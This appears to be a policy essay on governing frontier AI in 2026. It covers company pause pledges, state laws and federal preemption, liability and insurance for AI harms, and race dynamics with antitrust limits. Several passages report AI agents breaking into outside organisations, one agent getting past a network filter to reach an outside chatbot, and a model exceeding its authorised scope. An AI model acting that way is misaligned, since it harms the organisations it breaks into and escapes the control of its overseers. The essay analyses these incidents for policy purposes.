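At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy added published risk reports and safety roadmaps, so outsiders gained some information but lost the firmer promise. The company may have had good reasons for the change, most obviously competition, but it made the change when the promise was about to become hard to keep, which is when a promise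 to pause is supposed to matter. Anthropic has also signed the EU's code of practice, which still commits it to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

The companies' conduct later in the year was better than this might lead one to expect.

| When (2026) | What the company did | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
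| August | Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | It had found that its models had broken into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

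OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the escape on 20 September triggered the September pause, but the Associated Press connected the pause with the agents' probing of US government websites during the summer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed that report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

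On a favourable reading, this is what Bessent meant when he said laboratories can slow down any time they want. No American official ordered the pauses, which delayed products in a very competitive market. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release. If a company will give up a flagship release because of its own test results, a regulator could have added little in that case.

The right-hand column of the table supports a less favourable reading. The August pauses came after break-ins at outside organisations. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules in late May, but the two-week pause became public only on 18 August. The pause did not fix the problem either, since another agent escaped 23 days after the largest run restarted. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra. By the time it shelved the successor, journalists, legislators and several governments were watching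 the company, so their scrutiny may have contributed as much to its restraint as its safety policy did.

Both readings fit the record, and each may be right about different months. OpenAI reacted slowly in the spring, after serious harm in the summer, and more quickly in September, when it stopped the affected run itself. It seems to have learned from its accidents. Learning this way is tolerable while the accidents are small, but very bad if the next one may be large. According to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Dublin in October that the incidents had been limited because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that this could change within a year or so without more work.

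Another question is who inside a company can halt training. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that "even staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace of change". The accord's board committee might give these staff someone to complain to. Outsiders had to take the companies' word that training had stopped. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the regulator decided when the plant could restart, and it took two years to agree.

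### The fight over state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop the states from filling the gap in federal law. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later, the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate about a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the letter declared the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. If the administration only wanted companies to carry first responsibility, it would have had no reason to oppose a law requiring them to write down how they did so.

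An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law, so the question of whether to override state AI laws has moved to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a first attempt in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year preemption. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover these subjects.

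The industry argues for a single national rule on the grounds that fifty sets of definitions would be costly, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this case at a debate on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The industry's argument is fair for chatbots and age checks but weaker for frontier developers, who are few, rich and already subject to the more detailed European code.

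The November elections changed the bill's direction. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

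A federal floor would be hard to apply when a state law was stricter on one duty and weaker on another. For example, federal law might require an audit every two years and a report of every escape, while a state required annual audits but reports only of escapes that injured someone. A court would have to decide which law was "more protective" overall or compare them duty by duty. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also raises the question of who would decide.

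The new Congress meets in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The House majority is enough to pass the bill, but in the Senate the bill would normally need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, its supporters would need around 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

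## Who pays when an AI system causes damage

Fines under these state laws go to the state. If an escaped AI agent wrecked a hospital's computers, the hospital would get none of that money and would have to sue whoever was liable. Bessent considers this liability the best safeguard against internal risks, so his division of labour depends on whether such a victim could win in court and collect damages.

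### How liability makes a developer careful

In 1947 an American appeal court heard a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under his test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than this expected loss.

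Suppose isolating a laboratory's test network costs $1 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a break-in that would cost somebody else $100 million. Isolation prevents an expected loss of $2 million a year, so it is worth buying. The laboratory has good reason to buy it if it has to pay for the damage from break-ins.

The argument assumes that the victim notices the damage, learns whose system caused it and can prove a case, and that the company can afford to pay. Australia might not have noticed the damage without OpenAI's email.

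When those conditions hold, liability can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors didn't need to show how much each had lost. The victim of a break-in has no set range of damages to claim.

### Three routes to compensation

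In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage of a kind that the law compensates. When an autonomous agent did the act, the court looks at how the people running it set up the test, whether they monitored it and what they did about early warnings. An employer is automatically liable for damage an employee causes by driving carelessly for work, but an AI agent is not a legal person and no settled rule makes its developer automatically liable for what it does.

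A company may reply that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. California has removed one version of this defence. Since January 2026, a business that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability there by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The business can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that it took proper care.

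If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it would have a fairly good case on foreseeability, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents break the rules weeks earlier. It would have difficulty getting compensation, because American courts are reluctant to award it for carelessness that causes financial loss without injuring anybody or damaging property. The cost of investigating a break-in is mostly that kind of loss.

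The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking recover such costs if they exceed $5,000. But it applies only if somebody intentionally entered the computer without permission, and it excludes claims about negligent software design. A victim could therefore lose under one law because the loss was only financial, and under the other because nobody meant to cause it.

Under *product liability*, a maker is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. In theory it doesn't matter whether the maker was careless, but most American states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which is close to judging whether the designer was careful. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company,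 after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the point.

This route would fail for most of the 2026 break-ins for a simpler reason. The agents came from models that were being tested, and nobody had sold or supplied them.

Under *strict liability* the victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. English judges applied it in 1868 to a mill owner whose reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, and American courts apply it to blasting with explosives. The activity must be uncommon and seriously dangerous even when everyone takes care. Training a frontier model arguably meets both conditions, though judges have usually had physical harm in mind. Using a chatbot does not qualify because it is far too common.

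| Route | What the victim must prove | An agent escapes from a test | A customer's agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of care, which caused damage that the law recognises | Possible, but financial loss alone may not count | Possible against the developer, the customer or both |
| Product liability | A defect, which caused the damage | Probably unavailable, as nobody supplied a product | Available where the law treats software as a product |
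| Strict liability | That a dangerous activity caused the damage | The best fit, but no established rule covers AI | Doubtful, because such use is common |

### Europe's new product law

The European Union has done the most to adapt product liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind.

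The new directive deals with autonomous behaviour better than most laws do. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge then did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

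It also helps victims prove their claims. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. For an American model, a European importer or representative may also be liable, which would let the victim sue someone in Europe.

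Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so neither Hugging Face nor an Australian government agency could have used such a law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether that exception covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers.

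A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses and public bodies more. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover fault-based claims for any type of damage that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's proven breach of duty had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A Dutch port with wrecked computers must therefore rely on ordinary Dutch negligence law, without the directive's help in proving fault and causation.

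### What American victims can use

The American safety laws described earlier are of little direct use to victims. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out that Illinois's SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue, and California's SB 53 gives no such right to people harmed by a breach. A company's published safety framework could still be useful evidence of what the company thought reasonable.

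US legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would let people sue a developer for defective design, poor instructions or warnings, or a broken express warranty. A business that deployed the system would be liable as a developer if it materially and substantially changed the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and so caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create similar claims nationwide. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would instead protect developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

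No court appears to have ruled on any of the 2026 break-ins, so how judges would treat an escaped agent is still a guess.

### Who asked for an exemption

Bessent told Congress on 15 September that the laboratories were asking for a liability exemption. In his CNBC interview six days later, Pringle reports, he said that they had tried to obtain a "liability shield" the week before. The companies' public requests fit this description less well than he suggested.

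The clearest request for an exemption came earlier in the year, in Illinois. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February, concerned "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, to give the bill its proper title, covers such harm only if it comes about in one of two ways:

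- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would owe nothing for harm it had not caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol until the model's release. It could omit these documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or to give a federal agency access for testing.

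The exemption's oddest feature is its threshold. If an autonomous model injured 99 people, they could sue for ordinary carelessness, but if it injured 100, all of them would have to prove recklessness.

OpenAI supported the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told *Wired* that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates its effect, since people could still sue over smaller harms and reckless conduct. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not typically matter in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent would be very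 hard with AI.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As Munis describes it, the bill would have added liability for harm to children without changing who pays for a catastrophe. Both bills stalled. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) records no action after 18 February, and Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that OpenAI's preferred bill went back to the assignments committee on 22 May after missing a deadline.

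| When (2026) | Who | What it asked for | Would it exempt anyone from damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI | Passage of SB 3444 | Yes, for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless |
| April | Anthropic | Defeat of SB 3444, passage of SB 3261 | No |
| June | OpenAI | A federal framework that overrides state laws on frontier safety | It depends on the wording |
| September | OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | No |
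| September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A narrow waiver for certain safety conversations | No: it concerned competition law |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) says that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors". A conditional exemption like the one in SB 3444 is arguably not a blanket safe harbor, so OpenAI could support both the bill and this principle without contradicting itself.

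The document also asks Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Most American claims for damages rest on state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked a patient's lawsuit over a burst catheter, because a duty to pay damages is a requirement too. A judge could read a federal AI law the same way. Congress could avoid this with one sentence preserving claims for damages, and anyone who shares Bessent's view can check whether the final text of the FRONTIER Act includes it.

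OpenAI's requests in September were different again. Writing as the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) asks for no exemption in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants companies to give prompt written notice to organisations whose security their models have breached, which would make it easier for those organisations to sue. He also endorses California's SB 813, but only as a process for approving independent assessors, and does not mention the protection in lawsuits that its first version offered.

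Bessent was therefore right about what OpenAI had supported in the spring. His complaint does not fit Anthropic well, because the waiver that FedScoop quotes from Amodei's essay would have let rivals discuss safety and had no provision on paying victims. Either company may have asked for more in private, but Bessent has not produced any such request.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

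Even without a legal exemption, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a planned training run has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. If the developer has assets of $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and bankruptcy in effect exempts it from the other nine-tenths of the expected damage.

A precaution that halves the chance of disaster therefore saves $2.5 billion in expected damage but only $0.25 billion in expected liability for the company. If the precaution costs $1 billion, society should want it, but a company that considered only its liability would refuse. A developer could widen this gap by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. The developer's market value may be far above $50 billion, which gives shareholders more to lose, but much of that value would vanish after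 the accident and could not be used to pay for the damage.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to restore some of the lost incentive. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced, unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies. He would also require developers to carry insurance. His most original suggestion is to award *punitive damages* after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, and normally only for malicious or reckless conduct.

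In the example, the company avoids liability for $4.5 billion of the expected damage. Suppose the same training run also has a 30% chance of a lesser accident costing $100 million. If that accident happened, a court could make up the difference by adding $15 billion in punitive damages, since 30% of $15 billion is $4.5 billion. The company could pay that, and the prospect of paying it would give the company a reason to buy the billion-dollar precaution.

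However, the award would be 150 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the punitive damages would be $900 million, which would add only $270 million to the company's expected costs. Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation and a more permissive Supreme Court.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, from evidence that experts dispute. A company that expected a $15 billion award against it after a near miss would have a strong reason to hide the incident. Strict liability might also lead developers to hold back systems that did more good than harm, because they would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. This objection is fair for ordinary uses of AI but less persuasive for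 the most dangerous experiments, where most of the possible loss would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

Weil and Bessent agree that removing liability is a mistake. Weil told Munis that near-total protection for extreme events was "the opposite direction that we should be moving in". But Weil thinks existing liability is too weak, whereas Bessent speaks as if keeping it were enough.

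### The nuclear answer

Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Tran describes how American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might ruin them, while insurers couldn't predict the damage and Washington did not want unlimited liability. The solution that developed in the United States and Europe has six parts:

1. *Strict liability.* The victim must prove that the accident caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.
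2. *Channelling.* All liability goes to the operator of the plant, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.
3. *A cap.* The law limits how much the operator has to pay.
4. *Compulsory insurance.* The operator must have insurance or other funds ready to cover its liability.
5. *A shared industry pool.* If one plant's insurance runs out, the owners of the other plants contribute.
6. *State funds.* Public money covers some or all of what remains, up to a further limit.

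No system has all six in exactly this form. The American system, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, began with about $60 million of private insurance and a federal guarantee of $500 million. The act originally left the question of strict liability to state law, and Congress arranged for operators to waive their main defences only in 1966, although Tran credits the act with imposing strict liability from the start. Victims in the United States may also sue a supplier, though the operator's insurance covers the claim. Since the 1970s the industry pool has gradually replaced the federal guarantee for commercial reactors.

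| System | What the operator must cover | What others add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | $500 million of insurance for each site | Up to about $166 million for each of about 95 reactors, after an accident | About $16 billion |
| Paris Convention with the Brussels supplement, as amended from 2022 | At least €700 million | €500 million from the state where the plant is, then €300 million from all member states | €1.5 billion |
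| Vienna Convention, as amended in 1997 | At least 300 million special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund (about $400 million); the state may supply up to half | A separate convention provides an international fund for states that join it | At least about $400 million |

The American pool gives each company a reason to watch the others, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. Months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants, and an insurer owned by the power companies considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which the first layer of insurance covered, and no accident has yet required money from the pool.

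### The shield inside the nuclear model

The cap on damages is a partial liability shield. In a $500 billion accident, a $16 billion fund would cover about 3% of the damage. If the chance of such an accident were 1%, the whole industry's expected payment would be $0.16 billion, less than a third of what the developer in the earlier example faced without a cap. Most of that money would come from insurers and the developer's competitors. For damage beyond what the fund covers, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

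Some countries don't cap liability, but bankruptcy still limits how much a company can pay. Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit and required it to have 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen. The government financed the payments through a special fund and took control of the company.

Still, nuclear law frees victims from having to prove fault and ensures that money is available, in return for capping liability. The Supreme Court relied partly on this exchange when it upheld Price-Anderson in 1978. SB 3444 would have taken away claims for the largest harms if developers published two documents online, without requiring any money to be set aside for victims.

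The original reason for the cap also doesn't apply to AI. Congress limited liability because companies would not build reactors without a limit, whereas AI companies are building models as fast as they can under ordinary liability. A government could therefore ask them to carry insurance and pay into a shared pool without offering a cap. Bessent's "no exemption" is compatible with that arrangement, but not with copying all of Price-Anderson, including its cap.

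### Finding the operator, the insurer and the money

Channelling liability to a single party is the hardest part of the nuclear model to transfer to AI. A nuclear plant has one operator, who controls the site and holds the licence. An AI agent may involve a company that trained the model, another that adapted it, a cloud provider that runs it and a customer who gives it instructions and passwords. Making the developer pay for all damage is easier for victims, who need to find only one defendant, and it spares the other companies from insuring against the same accident.

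Making the developer alone liable could also burden the wrong party. Suppose a bank ignores the developer's warnings, gives an agent unrestricted access to its payment system and switches off the monitoring to save money. The bank would have little reason to be careful with other people's money if only the developer were liable. The Illinois product liability bill handles this better, because a deployer that changes or misuses the system takes on the developer's liability.

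India tried a compromise for nuclear power in 2010. With the deadly 1984 Bhopal gas leak in mind, its parliament kept the operator liable to victims but let it recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and India dropped the rule in December 2025. An AI law could instead let the developer recover money from a careless customer. This would cause less difficulty than India's rule because developers don't depend on customers for essential supplies, though a small customer might be unable to repay a large claim.

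None of this is a problem when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, because one company built it, ran it and was able to stop it. Channelling liability would make most sense in that case and least sense for an open-weight model that a stranger has altered. If publishers had to pay for every attack that used an altered model, few companies would publish open-weight models, and Bessent wants American companies to publish more of them. He has not said how he would reconcile this with his principle that creators are liable for what they build.

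Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell cover. Tran notes that Lloyd's and others have begun to insure AI risks, and argues that private insurance works best when harm is foreseeable and limited. Other insurers have been reducing their exposure, and since January 2026 standard American policy forms have let them exclude generative AI from general business cover. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, less than a thousandth of the damage in the example. Insurers could not easily cover the rest, since they paid only about $140 billion for all the world's natural disasters in 2024.

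A pool of developers could provide more money. To match the second layer of Price-Anderson, six companies would each have to promise to pay about $2.6 billion after an accident, which the largest could probably raise. But six developers that use similar methods might discover the same weakness in the same month, whereas 95 reactors are unlikely to fail at once. Developers also compete more fiercely than power companies do, and each would have to help pay for accidents caused by a rival's haste.

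Using public money to compensate victims is more controversial. Tran considers the international scheme that compensated people in poorer countries for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. It reached people in countries with weak courts and let manufacturers deliver quickly. But vaccines served an obvious public purpose, while AI is mainly a commercial product, and a state-backed fund could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Companies that expected the state to pay might also take more risks. Tran finds much more scholarly support for no-fault compensation than for schemes that the state fully underwrites, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

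That exception may matter more as governments test and use the models themselves. If an agent escaped during a test that an official had requested, Washington would find it harder to refuse to pay anything than if a company had lost the agent on its own.

### Suing across a border

A foreign victim has to find a court that will hear the case, establish which country's law applies and then collect the money. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal abroad. The claim did not go ahead, but even this small case raised questions about where to sue and under which law.

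European courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The port of Rotterdam, in the earlier example, could sue under Dutch law in the Netherlands. It would then have to take the judgment to California, where the company's assets are. California courts generally enforce foreign awards of compensation if the trial was fair, but not foreign fines. Punitive damages are also hard to enforce abroad. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which neither the United States nor China has ratified, lets courts refuse to enforce them. Weil's remedy would therefore work best against a company with assets in the United States.

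The two countries can still enforce each other's judgments, but the process can be slow. In March 1994 a helicopter made by the Californian manufacturer Robinson crashed into the Yangtze. Two Chinese companies sued in Los Angeles, and Robinson persuaded the court that China was the better place for the case. A court in Hubei awarded the companies about $6.5 million in 2004. In 2009 a federal court in California ordered Robinson to pay, and Robinson lost its appeal in 2011, seventeen years after the crash. A hospital in Shanghai with a claim against an American laboratory would probably face a similarly long process.

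Americans have also had trouble getting compensation from foreign companies. Thousands of homeowners claimed that plasterboard from the Chinese company Taishan gave off gases that corroded their wiring. Taishan at first ignored the lawsuits, and later stopped taking part in them. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part. In 2019 Taishan agreed to pay $248 million. The order worked because the group had American business to lose. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes free model weights may have no American business, so the hospital in Ohio might win its case but never collect the damages.

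The nuclear conventions avoid much of this. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and the other member states must enforce the judgments. Foreign victims have the same rights as local ones. These rules apply only among members. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention in 1986 and paid nothing to the countries that Chernobyl contaminated, and China is outside both systems today.

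For AI, a rule like this would send most foreign victims to courts in California or China, where the companies they were suing are based. Victims might distrust those courts, but the companies' records, engineers and money are there. Under space law, the victim's government can instead claim compensation directly from the launching state, which spares the victim a lawsuit but makes taxpayers pay for a company's accident.

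## Agreements that bind states and developers together

Victims can sue only after the damage is done. By then, the developer has already decided how fast to go, with its rivals in mind. Bessent says developers can slow down whenever they want. If competition in fact prevents this, part of the internal risk comes from the race between developers, and no developer can remove that part alone.

### Can one laboratory slow down?

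David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave a fuller version of Bessent's argument in a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they have a duopoly at the frontier and claim their lead is growing, so they have little to fear from anyone behind them. He added that they would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers would pay for predictable models after the Hugging Face breach. He suspected that their request for rules was an attempt to shut out competitors.

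The two companies might well be able to slow down together. But Sacks also told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended, and then said the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law is likely to forbid such an agreement between the two leading firms.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, he writes, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. Second, he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

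Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies agree common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone. The second, he says, requires the whole industry and, for some kinds of co-ordination, the government.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the letter as claiming that nobody can slow down alone, which is stronger than the letter's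 wording. The signatories also disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

So the disagreement is mostly about cost. Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down a little. In late November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog article hostile to him. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year also support Bessent. But a company that can afford a six-week delay may not be able to afford a year-long one, which is closer to what Amodei says safety research needs.

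### A race between two firms

An example from game theory shows what each side gets right. Two firms each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are profits, in any unit.

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 12 |
| Firm A races | A gets 12, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows, A gets 12 by racing and 8 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 4 each, though each would get 8 if both slowed.

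Now suppose that a firm that races must expect to pay damages of 5 on average. If its rival slows, racing brings 12 − 5 = 7, which is less than the 8 from slowing. If its rival races, racing brings 4 − 5 = −1, which is less than the 2 from slowing. Slowing is better in both cases, so both firms slow without any agreement. Any expected liability above 4 has this effect, which is the strongest form of Bessent's argument.

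An expected liability between 2 and 4 is not enough to make both firms slow down. At 3, a firm whose rival slows gets 9 by racing and 8 by slowing, while a firm whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 2 by slowing. Each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is that one races and the other slows. Bankruptcy and the difficulty of proving a claim can easily push the expected liability below 4.

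If only firm A is liable, the result is worse for A. It slows because it would lose money by racing. Firm B, which is in another country and out of reach of the courts, would still get 12 by racing and only 8 by slowing, so it races and A gets 2. American liability could therefore restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which are subject to the same courts, but it would not restrain a Chinese laboratory with no American business. Bessent wants the companies to be liable and the United States to keep its lead over China, but liability strong enough to slow the companies could reduce that lead.

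The example is much simpler than reality, where there are more than two firms and each can slow down by degrees. The numbers include profits but not the harm an accident would do to people. Sacks would say that 12 is too high a profit for a firm whose customers no longer trust it. Some managers may also accept a loss for the sake of safety.

The largest omission is that real firms choose repeatedly. Suppose each firm slows as long as the other does, and races in every later round once the other has cheated. A cheat gets 12 once and 4 from then on, while an honest firm gets 8 every time. If *d* is the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one, staying honest pays when

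8 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*),

which works out as *d* ≥ ½. A firm that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one has no reason to cheat, even without liability.

That result holds only if each firm finds out quickly when the other cheats and both care enough about later rounds. The first condition is a good argument for evaluators inside the companies. The second is harder to meet, because a firm that believes a few months' lead in recursive self-improvement would put it permanently ahead will give later rounds little weight and race now. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is therefore also a reason to expect that informal restraint won't last.

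### The antitrust waiver

Firms could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a co-ordinated pause in AI development might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. That section forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to restrict output.

A safety motive may not protect the firms from antitrust liability. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids might lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978, holding that a company can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful. Rivals may also use co-operation on safety to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using a joint programme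 on pollution controls to delay the controls' introduction. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

Less ambitious co-operation is easier to defend. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from plainly useful co-operation.

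The companies may have wanted more than the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei requested. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them co-ordinate a slowdown.

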